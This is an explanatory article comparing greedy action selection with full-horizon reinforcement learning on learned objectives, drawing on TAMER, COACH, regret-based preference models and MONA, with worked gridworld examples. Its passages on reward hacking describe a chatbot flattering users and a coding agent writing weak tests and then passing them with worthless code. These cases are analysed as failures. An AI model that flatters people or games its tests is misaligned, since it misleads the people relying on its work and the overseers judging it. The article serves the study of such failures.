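# Safety Tradeoffs of Greedy Action Selection versus Long-Horizon Optimization of Learned Objectives

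## What greedy choice and long-run optimization mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Rewards are easy to define in chess, where a win can score 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a robot that should tidy a kitchen or a chatbot that should give honest advice. Engineers therefore collect judgments of the system's behavior from people or other programs and fit a scoring function to them. This function is called a learned objective, and it gives an imperfect estimate of how good an action or outcome is.

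A designer can use such a score in two ways. Under greedy action selection, the system takes whichever action scores highest at each step. Under full-horizon reinforcement learning, the system learns to maximize the total score over a whole task, accepting low scores early to get higher ones later. Long-run optimization can therefore discover plans that a greedy system would miss. Some of these plans are brilliant, but others earn a high total only because the score is wrong at some step. Safety researchers have proposed optimizing one step at a time to protect against the bad plans, though the amount of protection depends on what the score already contains.

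### States, rewards and returns

The standard terms come from the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice that Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent (the learner) is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess.

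The next reward alone can be a poor guide to action. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Searching brings in more cans than waiting for someone to hand one over, but it drains the battery, and the robot loses 3 points if the battery runs out and it has to be rescued. Recharging earns no immediate reward, so a robot that considered only the next reward would never recharge.

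What the agent should maximize instead is the return, the sum of the rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that comes one step late counts as 9. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The discount factor therefore acts as a soft limit on how far ahead rewards matter. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards a training or planning procedure takes into account. A designer can shorten it by discounting more heavily or by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps.

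How long a step lasts depends partly on how it is defined. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-horizon training, defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy could react to. A chatbot's whole reply is then one step, even though the model produces it as hundreds of successive tokens (word fragments). *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) also treats the whole reply as one step, because token-by-token generation is a way of searching for a high-scoring reply and the person plays no part until the reply is complete. A system that chooses one step at a time can therefore still do a good deal of calculation within each step.

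### Value, advantage and the coin

Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is over the long run. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them in terms of the expected return, written E[G]:

V(s) = E[G], starting in state s and following the policy

Q(s, a) = E[G], starting in state s, taking action a, and following the policy after that

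A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of being in a state, and Q is the value of taking a particular action there. The advantage, A, is how much better or worse that action is than what the policy would ordinarily do, counting later consequences. All three depend on the policy. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, each stroke gives a reward of −1. A player who only putts needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6. The best player with a free choice of clubs needs three, so the tee has a value of −3. When the policy is the best possible one, A is called the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for all the others.

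Now take a task with a single decision. An agent can pick up a coin, which pays 1 and ends the task, or it can wait, which pays 0 now and 10 at the next step. Without discounting, and with the best policy as the yardstick, the numbers are these:

| Action | Reward now | Q | V | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 1 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that is greedy on reward takes the coin, while one that is greedy on Q or advantage waits. Q and advantage rank the actions the same way because advantage is Q minus V, and V is the same for both actions. All these agents choose the action with the highest score, so greedy choice is short-sighted only if the score leaves out later rewards. Sutton and Barto make the same point about optimal values in general. An agent that has them can look one step ahead and still act optimally over the long run, because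 the values already include all later rewards. With optimal Q, it doesn't even need to know where its actions lead. But a person or an earlier computation must first look ahead to work out those values.

With discounting, waiting is worth 10γ, so a full-horizon agent waits as long as γ is above 0.1. This threshold depends on the rewards. If the agent repeatedly chose between 1 now and 2 a step later, the threshold would be γ = 0.5.

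Unlike raw reward, the optimal advantage leads greedy and full-horizon agents to the same choices. If a designer uses it as the reward for a full-horizon agent, taking the coin gives −9, while waiting gives 0 and then 0 again, so the agent waits, as the greedy one does. Knox and colleagues prove the general case: if the highest reward available in every state is 0, the greedy choices are optimal for any discount factor. No return can exceed 0, and an agent can always get 0 by taking the best action each time. Every state is therefore worth 0, and the Q of an action is its immediate reward. This agreement holds for a perfect score, but the two methods diverge when the score contains errors, as learned scores do.

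### Three things that "myopic" can mean

Writers on this subject often call a system "myopic", using one word for a score, a training procedure and a state of mind.

Myopic scores, such as the raw rewards of 1 and 0 in the coin task, leave out later consequences. The optimal advantage is also a single number for a single action, but it reflects those consequences.

Myopic training, or myopic optimization, credits each action only with its own immediate score. Farquhar and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as searching for a policy that maximizes the current reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. Their myopic version drops that sum, which is the same as setting γ to 0. Such training can still produce far-sighted behavior if the score reflects an action's expected later consequences. For instance, the score may be an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate,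 made before the outcome is seen, of how useful an action will be. Something close to this combination was widely used before it had a name. Knox and colleagues observe that the makers of early chatbots, including ChatGPT, trained each reply as a separate task even though the conversation continued. This makes good sense if the learned score is actually an advantage, but it is hard to justify if the score is a reward, which should be summed over the conversation.

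The remaining sense concerns whether the trained system itself aims at anything beyond the present step. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by alignment researchers, calls the absence of such aims "myopic cognition" and distinguishes it from myopic training, which may produce it but does not guarantee it. The essay says that nobody has a precise account of myopic cognition. Its test case is a button that gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. An agent with no concern for the future should press it. But an agent might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, leaving it 9 points better off than if both had pressed. Or it might have the goal "do not press the button", which concerns only the present moment but leads to the same behavior as patience.

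*Non-myopia stories* (2023) lists further routes from myopic training to far-sighted behavior. Training may favor simple goals, which may happen to be long-term, or an outer loop of training may select for agents that plan. These are thought experiments, not findings, and the stranger ones apply only to systems that can reason about their own training, which a small gridworld program cannot do. They still point to a real limit, which Farquhar and colleagues accept for their own method. Myopic training removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise supply for harmful long-range plans, but a model that became inclined toward such plans some other way, say through the character its developers gave it, may still act on them.

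### How a learned objective goes wrong

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the usual recipe for fitting a score to judgments. A person watches two clips of behavior, of equal length, and picks the better one. The engineers assume that the choice depends, with some randomness, on the difference between the clips' total scores S₁ and S₂:

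probability of preferring clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

Two options with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88%. A program then adjusts the scoring function to make the choices people made as probable as possible, so nobody has to supply a score.

Errors can enter in several ways. The judgments may be bad, since people overlook things and tend to overrate answers that agree with them. The formula may misdescribe how people judge, for instance by assuming that they consider only the rewards inside a clip and not where it ends. Comparisons also don't fix the zero point, because adding the same constant to every score changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Such a shift doesn't affect greedy choice, but it can reverse a full-horizon agent's decision. If every score in the coin task is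 lowered by 10, taking the coin ends the task with −9, while waiting gives −10 and then 0, so the agent that used to wait now takes the coin.

The clips also cover only some of the situations a system can get into, and elsewhere the score is extrapolated. Distribution shift is the gap between the situations on which engineers fitted the learned objective and those the trained system reaches. Training widens this gap because a system reaches new situations as it gets better at collecting the score. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. In Go the reward is exactly right, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward is only an estimate, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a good one that humans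 had never found, or the score may be wrong in that unfamiliar situation, and an overseer often cannot tell which.

Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high score in a way the designer would not want. Sutton and Barto warn of a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces and learns to capture them even when that loses the game. Farquhar and colleagues classify such behavior by the number of steps it needs. A single-step hack takes one action, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear and the rater gives the reply a higher score. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that raise the score only in combination, as when a coding agent writes weak tests and then passes them with worthless code. They consider multi-step hacks harder to catch because there are far more sequences than single actions, and an early action can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable.

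Overoptimization is the stage at which true performance falls as the learned score rises. In the chess case, captures and wins would probably rise together for a while, since taking pieces usually helps. Past some point, the program would capture more pieces by playing in ways that lose games. Reward hacking is one behavior that can lead to this stage.

Noise alone can push a score in the same direction, without any planning. Choosing the highest of many estimates favors those that err upward, which is why, as François-Lavet and colleagues note, learned Q-values tend to be too high. If ten equally good actions have scores that are off by independent, normally distributed amounts, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations too high. Greedy selection is just as prone to this error, so choosing one step at a time is not a general cure for overoptimization.

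### Moving the foresight into the score

The coin task shows where it might help. If the second step is really worth −5, but its learned score is still 10 because nobody ever judged that situation, a full-horizon agent waits in order to collect the 10. An agent trained one step at a time on the approval of an overseer who expects nothing from waiting takes the coin instead. The second step's score is still wrong, and an agent that stumbled into that state would still act on it, but no earlier action earns credit for leading there.

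Suppose instead that the overseer mistakenly believes in the 10. The overseer then gives waiting a high approval score, so the one-step agent waits and loses 5. Building foresight into the score does not correct errors in that foresight.

Or suppose that the 10 is real but the overseer does not foresee it. The agent takes the coin and forgoes the 9 extra points it would have earned with full-horizon training. This is capability loss, the true performance that a designer gives up by shortening the horizon. AlphaGo's move is another example. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no human overseer could have predicted how strong it was, so training on human approval would have given the program little incentive to play it.

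Real systems mix these situations, and only experiments can show in what proportions. If the foresight is in the score rather than the optimizer, which errors become harmless, which remain, and how much capability does the designer give up?

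## Robots and game agents trained by human reward

Some of the earliest evidence comes from game programs and robots that people trained by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, began with a greedy system in 2008. When they later trained far-sighted learners with the same kind of feedback, many went in circles and never finished the task.

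### TAMER

In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"; Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watches the agent and presses a key when it does something good or bad. The program learns from these presses to predict how much reward the person would give for each action in each situation, and it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It learns nothing from steps where the person presses no key, since the person may have looked away or finished training.

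TAMER's discount factor is therefore 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads. For example, someone judging a move in Tetris can see whether a piece leaves a gap that will cause trouble later. The program then only has to predict the trainer's judgments, which is much easier than working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late reward.

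*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER with nine trainers in Tetris and 19 in mountain car. Mountain car is a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the credit for each reward from the trainer over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. In Tetris, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, while self-taught programs cleared five or fewer at that stage.

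The self-taught programs did far better in the end. The best of them cleared 586,103 lines in a game after 3,000 games of practice, whereas most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The short horizon doesn't account for all of this gap, because the self-taught programs also learned from the true score instead of a person's opinion. Greedy learning is also more work for the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out that the trainer has to micromanage the agent, since rewarding it only for success would teach it nothing about the steps leading to it.

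### Why a far-sighted learner circles

Other early projects did add up future human rewards, but most used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, although values below 0.9 are rare in ordinary reinforcement learning. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one. Knox and Stone pointed out this pattern in their 2012 paper *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and proposed an explanation.

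Their explanation starts from the fact that people give more reward than punishment. Of the 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Even eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

In a hypothetical maze, the episode ends when a robot reaches the goal. Four cells, A, B, C and D, form a square next to the goal. The trainer presses the reward key once when the robot moves from A to B, which is beside the goal, and would press it five times if the robot then stepped onto the goal. Instead the robot turns away to C, and the trainer presses the punishment key. The trainer presses nothing when the robot moves to D, then rewards it for returning to A.

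None of these presses is unreasonable, but the lap earns 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1 point. When the robot is at B again, it can step onto the goal for 5 points, or do another lap first and then step onto the goal, for 6 points. It faces the same choice after every lap, so without discounting it always pays to put off finishing. A bigger reward at the goal wouldn't help, because that reward would still be there after the next lap. With discounting, the two options at B are worth the following:

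| Discount factor | Finish now | Keep circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 5 | No limit |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the trainer would have to press the reward key 25 times at the goal to make finishing worthwhile. A greedy robot finishes at once because it compares only the immediate rewards, 5 and −1.

Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. It resembles the coin task, where shifting every score by the same amount changed the far-sighted agent's decision but not the greedy agent's. A generous trainer raises every score, which gives a far-sighted learner a reason to prolong the episode. Later gridworld experiments showed that estimation errors can create similar loops even without a generous trainer.

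### Testing different discount factors

Knox and Stone first tested this explanation in mountain car. They took the reward functions that 19 people had produced while training greedy agents, and had a reinforcement learning program maximize each one under 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. After about 3,500 practice episodes, the agents with no discounting (a factor of 1) never reached the hilltop within the 400-step limit for any of the 19 trainers. At a factor of 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the 19.

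For every trainer, the undiscounted agent nevertheless collected more predicted reward per episode than the greedy one, a clear case of overoptimization. The undiscounted agents performed well for a while before their performance collapsed, so a designer who stopped the test early would have missed the problem. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted agents, and all five were moving in circles.

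But these trainers had been teaching greedy agents, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent live, at one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a 30-cell maze, which took at least 19 moves, and training ended after it reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. All 10 agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the goal five times, as did 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. (Knox and Stone give the rates only as a chart, but their significance tests imply these counts.) The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance, so the experiment supports a short horizon but not necessarily a horizon of one step.

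Of the 42 reward functions, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. Some trainers noticed that praise was backfiring. One whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked, and at 0.99 and above most trainers gave more punishment than reward. But half of all the trainers who mostly punished still created a positive loop.

Making every score negative would remove the loops, but Knox and Stone reject this because the agent would then seek the quickest ending, good or bad. If a pit were closer than the goal, the agent would learn to jump into the pit.

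### Tasks that never end

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone (2013) found a better solution. They kept the maze, but reaching the goal now sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, and the learner kept counting rewards. In the invented example, if the robot starts at A, each trip to the goal now earns 6 points in two moves, while a lap of the square earns 1 point in four moves. Generous scoring also does less harm. When the task never ends, raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the best behavior, because the agent collects the extra amount whatever it does.

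This produced what Knox and Stone describe as the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) gives the fullest account of the results. With 20 to 23 trainers in each group, 14 of 20 agents reached the goal five times at a discount factor of 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99, and 12 of 23 at 1. The differences between the groups with discount factors below 1 were not statistically significant, so far-sighted agents were about as good as greedy ones at the task they had practiced.

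Agents with a discount factor of 0.99 adapted best when the maze changed. Knox and Stone blocked the best route two cells before the goal and tested the agents that had been trained successfully. None of the agents with discount factors of 0 or 0.7 found another route within 100 steps. One of 14 did at 0.9, 9 of 19 at 0.99, and 1 of 12 at 1. The greedy agents had learned which way to turn in familiar cells, which didn't help once the route was blocked. Many of the agents at 0.99 had also learned where the reward was, and they could plan a new route to it because the program gave them a map of the maze.

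In another test, the agents started from each of ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. This result is weaker evidence of foresight, because agents with different discount factors may have explored those cells to different degrees during training.

The solution depended on the maze being very small. The learner recalculated the long-run value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a task with millions of situations. Knox and Stone therefore tried a more practical planner, which simulated paths from the agent's current position. With this planner, at a discount factor of 0.99, the median time to reach the goal for the first time rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that generous feedback was again the cause. Every cell began with a value of 0, so the agent rated places where it had already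 received praise above places it had never visited, and stayed near them.

Weaker planning could also be an advantage. In a version of the maze with a pit, where reaching either the pit or the goal ended the episode, agents with the weaker planner were significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than agents with the thorough one. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being less likely to find the positive loops. A poor search, like a short horizon, can therefore protect a flawed score from exploitation. Knox and Stone recommended greedy learning for practical applications at the time, and far-sighted learning as a goal for research.

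### COACH and the moving yardstick

This section has so far treated the trainer's key presses as fixed scores for actions. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge actions this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two episodes, one group saw the dog behave badly, another saw it take a safe but slow route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the last episode, the dog took the slow route for all three groups, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50.

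People who had seen bad behavior gave the same step an average of +9.8, those who had seen the slow route gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. People apparently praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which measures an action against what the learner currently does. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 1 = 4. Once the learner switches to the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. The best action's own advantage falls from 9 to 0 as the learner adopts it. This would explain why trainers in several earlier studies gave less and less feedback as training went on, though they may also have been tired.

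People's feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. A dog that repeats its usual behavior has an advantage of 0, but people gave it −18.3, probably because they also compared its behavior with the best route they could see.

If feedback is an advantage, adding it up over an episode is unnecessary at best. With a fixed learner and no discounting, the advantage of a step in a predictable maze is

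A = r + V(next cell) − V(current cell)

where r is the true reward for the step. Around a loop, each cell's V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel and only the true rewards remain. If every step costs 1 point, a four-step loop totals −4, and the learner has no reason to circle. But real learners change during training. Praise for escaping an early bad habit stays in the data after the learner has improved, alongside feedback that the trainer gave by a higher standard. The values no longer cancel, and a loop can end up with a positive total.

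MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't add up future feedback. Positive feedback makes the action just taken more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. The researchers show that these one-step changes lead to a policy whose long-run return no small change would improve, provided the trainer's feedback is the advantage, which already accounts for the action's long-term effects.

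They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard far-sighted method, by having a program play the trainer in a small gridworld. It gave three kinds of feedback, and they ran each combination 99 times:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for reaching the goal or entering forbidden cells | Worked well | Could fail | Worked poorly unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
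| Also for every correct move | Failed by circling | Worked best | Worked well |
| Advantage over current behavior | Mostly struggled; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Worked best |

TAMER's failures in the last row show that greedy choice doesn't solve every problem with human feedback. Greedy choice avoids loops, but TAMER still treats each reward as a measurement of a fixed score. MacGlashan and colleagues showed the effect of this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still until it fell below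 the estimate for driving forward.

COACH learned all five behaviors tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave praise that tapered off, the kind of feedback COACH was built for, so an untrained user might see a smaller difference.

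## One learned function used in two ways in gridworlds

The COACH experiments suggested that people's feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward. If so, it is a mistake to treat the feedback as a reward and add it up over an episode. Knox and colleagues worked out the consequences of this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (AAAI 2024). They fitted one scoring function to comparisons between clips of behavior, then gave it to a greedy agent and a full-horizon agent. Both agents used the same scores, including any errors, so any difference in the behavior they aimed for came from the horizon.

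### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The usual recipe for fitting a score assumes that people compare the clips' partial returns, which are the sums of the rewards inside them. This assumption is the partial return model. In their 2022 paper on human preferences, Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model as an alternative. The regret of a clip measures how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones:

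regret = −(A\*₁ + A\*₂ + … + A\*ₙ)

A\*₁ is the optimal advantage of the first action in the clip, A\*₂ that of the second, and so on. A clip with only optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. Both models use the formula from the first section, in which the chance of picking a clip depends on the difference between two totals. They differ only in what goes into the totals.

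Suppose an agent in a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But a step away loses 1 point and leaves the agent one step farther from the goal, which will lose it another point, so the step's optimal advantage is −2. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip about 98% of the time.

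In tasks where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − partial return − V\*(end)

where V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. Someone who judges by regret therefore considers where a clip begins and ends as well as what happens in between. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two cars. One is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip stops. The other escapes a crash with a scrape, which costs some points. Partial return favors the first car and regret favors the second.

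The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent can stay safe for 0 points or take a bet with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The bet is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons can reveal whether the agent should bet. Someone who judges by regret prefers the bet when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers the safe choice when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always reveal which policies are best, while unlimited comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

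Another experiment tested which model better describes real people. Fifty participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid and then compared pairs of clips, giving 1,812 usable answers. On a standard measure of prediction error, where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Even the regret model leaves much of people's behavior unexplained.

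The regret model also assumes that people know a lot. *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences without a reward model, objects that people can estimate an advantage only if they understand how each action changes the world, and it proposes a model halfway between the two. Knox and colleagues had designed the delivery task so that participants could easily spot bad behavior but would struggle to work out the best route, and the regret model still predicted their choices better. But these participants had just practiced the task and knew what everything was worth, so they had much more information than someone judging an unfamiliar machine would.

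*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided that nothing is random. The difference between the models matters when people see clips of only part of the task.

### What the fitted score means

The fitting procedure from the first section is the same under either model. If people compared partial return, the sum of rewards, the procedure estimates the reward. If they compared regret, their choices depended on sums of optimal advantages, so it estimates the optimal advantage. An engineer who assumes partial return will call the result a reward function in both cases and train a full-horizon agent on it.

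The opposite mistake is to act greedily on a learned reward. In the grid where every step has a true reward of −1, an agent that is greedy on an accurate estimate of that reward has no basis for choosing a direction. Greedy choice is right only if the people who made the comparisons had already looked ahead. This dependence is the main argument for full-horizon training on a score of unknown origin. Knox and colleagues note that such training can work well whether people judged by partial return or by regret, so an engineer needn't know which they used.

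### When the horizon makes no difference

Greedy and full-horizon agents agree if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. Every state is then worth 0, so an action's long-run value equals its score. The true optimal advantage function meets this condition by definition.

The two agents can agree even when the scores are wrong. Engineers can take any learned scoring function and subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. This leaves the greedy agent's choices unchanged and makes the full-horizon agent choose the same actions, good or bad. Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 small gridworlds and found no difference in performance between the two agents.

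No plan can earn more than 0, and the greedy agent already earns 0, so the full-horizon agent has no multi-step hack to find. Single-step hacks are still possible. If an action wrongly has the highest score in its state, both agents will take it.

Knox and colleagues still advise against the correction, because it does harm if the score was in fact a reward. In the coin task from the first section, the correction changes the score for taking the coin from 1 to 0, for waiting from 0 to −1, and for the next step from 10 to 0. A full-horizon agent that used to wait now takes the coin, because the correction has removed the higher score that made waiting worthwhile.

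### How much damage errors can do

Without the correction, the highest learned score in a state will rarely be exactly 0, and the two agents can choose different actions. A short calculation gives each agent's worst-case regret over a whole episode, assuming that every learned score is within e of the true optimal advantage and that an episode lasts at most H steps.

In any state, the best action has a true advantage of 0, so its learned score is at least −e. The greedy agent picks the action with the highest learned score, which must also be at least −e. Since that score is off by at most e, the true advantage of the chosen action is at least −2e. The agent therefore loses at most 2e per step and 2eH per episode.

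The best policy's true advantages add up to 0, so its learned scores add up to at least −eH. The full-horizon agent picks a policy with a learned total at least that high. That policy's true total is at most eH lower than its learned total, so it is at least −2eH, and the full-horizon agent also loses at most 2eH.

If a designer knows only the size of the errors, these limits give no reason to prefer one method over the other. With errors of up to 0.1 and episodes of 100 steps, either agent can lose up to 20 points. But the greedy agent can lose at most 0.2 points in any one step, while the full-horizon agent can lose nearly all 20 in a single step if that step leads to a region where the scores are too high. Suppose a safe route is truly worth 0 but is scored 0.1 too low at every step, for a total of −10. If a harmful action and every step after it are scored 0.1 too high, that route totals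 10 minus the harm, so the full-horizon agent will accept any harm below 20. Greedy choice is therefore safer for a machine that can recover from many small mistakes but not from one large one, even though the limits are equal.

This guarantee requires the scores to be accurate to within e in every state that either agent might reach or consider. Few learned scores are that accurate far from their training data.

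### A corridor in which either agent can fail

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. In one example, a corridor has two cells, s1 and s2, followed by a goal that ends the episode. Every step gives a reward of −1. At s1 the agent can move right to s2 or bump into a wall and stay put. At s2 it can move right to the goal or go back to s1. The table gives the true optimal advantages and two faulty versions of them.

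| Cell | Action | True advantage | Version 1: 1.5 added everywhere | Version 2: uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Right | 0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| s1 | Bump the wall | −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| s2 | Right, to the goal | 0 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| s2 | Back to s1 | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |

In version 1, the shift doesn't affect the greedy agent, which moves right twice and reaches the goal. The full-horizon agent would earn 3 points by doing the same. But it earns 0.5 points every time it bumps the wall, so without discounting or a time limit it can stay there forever and collect an unlimited total. Walking back and forth between s1 and s2 earns the same average, 1 point every two steps. With discounting, walking back and forth earns more than bumping the wall because its 1.5-point step comes first, and the agent never finishes if the discount factor is above about 0.76.

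This is the same problem as the trainer-made loops in the previous section, but it can arise without a generous trainer. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant, so the true scores and version 1 fit such data equally well, and which one the engineer gets is arbitrary.

In version 2, the scores wrongly rank bumping the wall above moving right at s1. The greedy agent bumps the wall forever. The full-horizon agent compares an endless series of −0.1s with a one-time total of −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 and goes to the goal. It does this for any discount factor above about 0.62. A long horizon can therefore overcome a local error, because the penalties for staying in the wrong place keep adding up. This works here only because the wall's score is negative; if it were +0.1, both agents would keep bumping the wall.

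### Which agent wins in practice

Knox and colleagues looked for a way to predict which agent would do better. They define a loop as any sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same state, and they look for the loop with the highest total learned score. If that total is positive, a full-horizon agent will avoid ending the episode, because it can go around the loop forever. If it is negative, the agent will end the episode, because staying costs more and more. Whether that helps depends on whether ending the episode is truly the right thing to do:

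| Highest loop total | Best behavior ends the episode | Best behavior never ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy does as well or better | Full-horizon does as well or better |
| Negative | Full-horizon does as well or better | Greedy does as well or better |

The corresponding table in both the preprint and the AAAI version of the paper has the two methods the other way around. That contradicts the explanation next to it and the corridor example, so the table here follows the explanation.

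The researchers tested the rule in 90 gridworlds of 3 to 10 cells. In 60 of them, the best behavior was to end the episode. In the other 30, each step earned a point and the best behavior was to keep going. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices contained random noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those fit the rule. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal and the difference was small.

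The rule came from an analysis of 90 small gridworlds, so these runs illustrate it more than they independently test it. The reasoning is sound for tasks without discounting. But Knox and colleagues couldn't explain why one learned score has a positive loop and another a negative one. A designer who trains a full-horizon agent on such a score therefore can't tell in advance whether the agent will try to end the episode or avoid ending it.

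They found a partial remedy, which is to let some clips run past the end of the episode. After the agent reaches the goal, the clip continues with steps in which nothing happens and the score is 0. In the corridor, one two-step clip might show the agent entering the goal from s2 and then resting, while another shows it bumping the wall twice. The true scores total 0 and −2, which predicts that people will choose the first clip 88% of the time. With 1.5 added to every real move, the totals are 1.5 and 1, which predicts only 62%. The shifted scores therefore fit the data worse than the true scores, which steers the fitting program away from them.

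In 30 larger gridworlds of 15 to 150 cells, adding these steps significantly improved the full-horizon agent at every training set size except the smallest (300 comparisons). It made little difference to the greedy agent. (A chart caption in the paper swaps the two agents, but the text and an appendix support this reading.) The added steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, so some arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode remained.

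Knox and colleagues write on their conference poster that performance without the remedy can be "catastrophically poor". On their scale, random behavior scores 0 and the best behavior scores 1, but an agent that never finishes can score −1,000 or −10,000. The researchers counted every score below −1 as −1 to keep such cases from dominating the averages, so the averages make performance look better than it was.

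### Faster learning, and what the worlds leave out

An agent does learn faster when its reward is an advantage instead of the true reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that engineers can add hints to a reward without changing the best behavior. In an undiscounted task, the hint for each step is the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. If these are the true optimal values and the task involves no randomness, the new reward is exactly the optimal advantage, by the same formula as in the discussion of COACH. In the corridor, the old reward is −1 for every move, so an untrained agent can't learn from its first step which move is better. The new reward is 0 for moving right and −1 for bumping the wall, so the agent can learn this right away.

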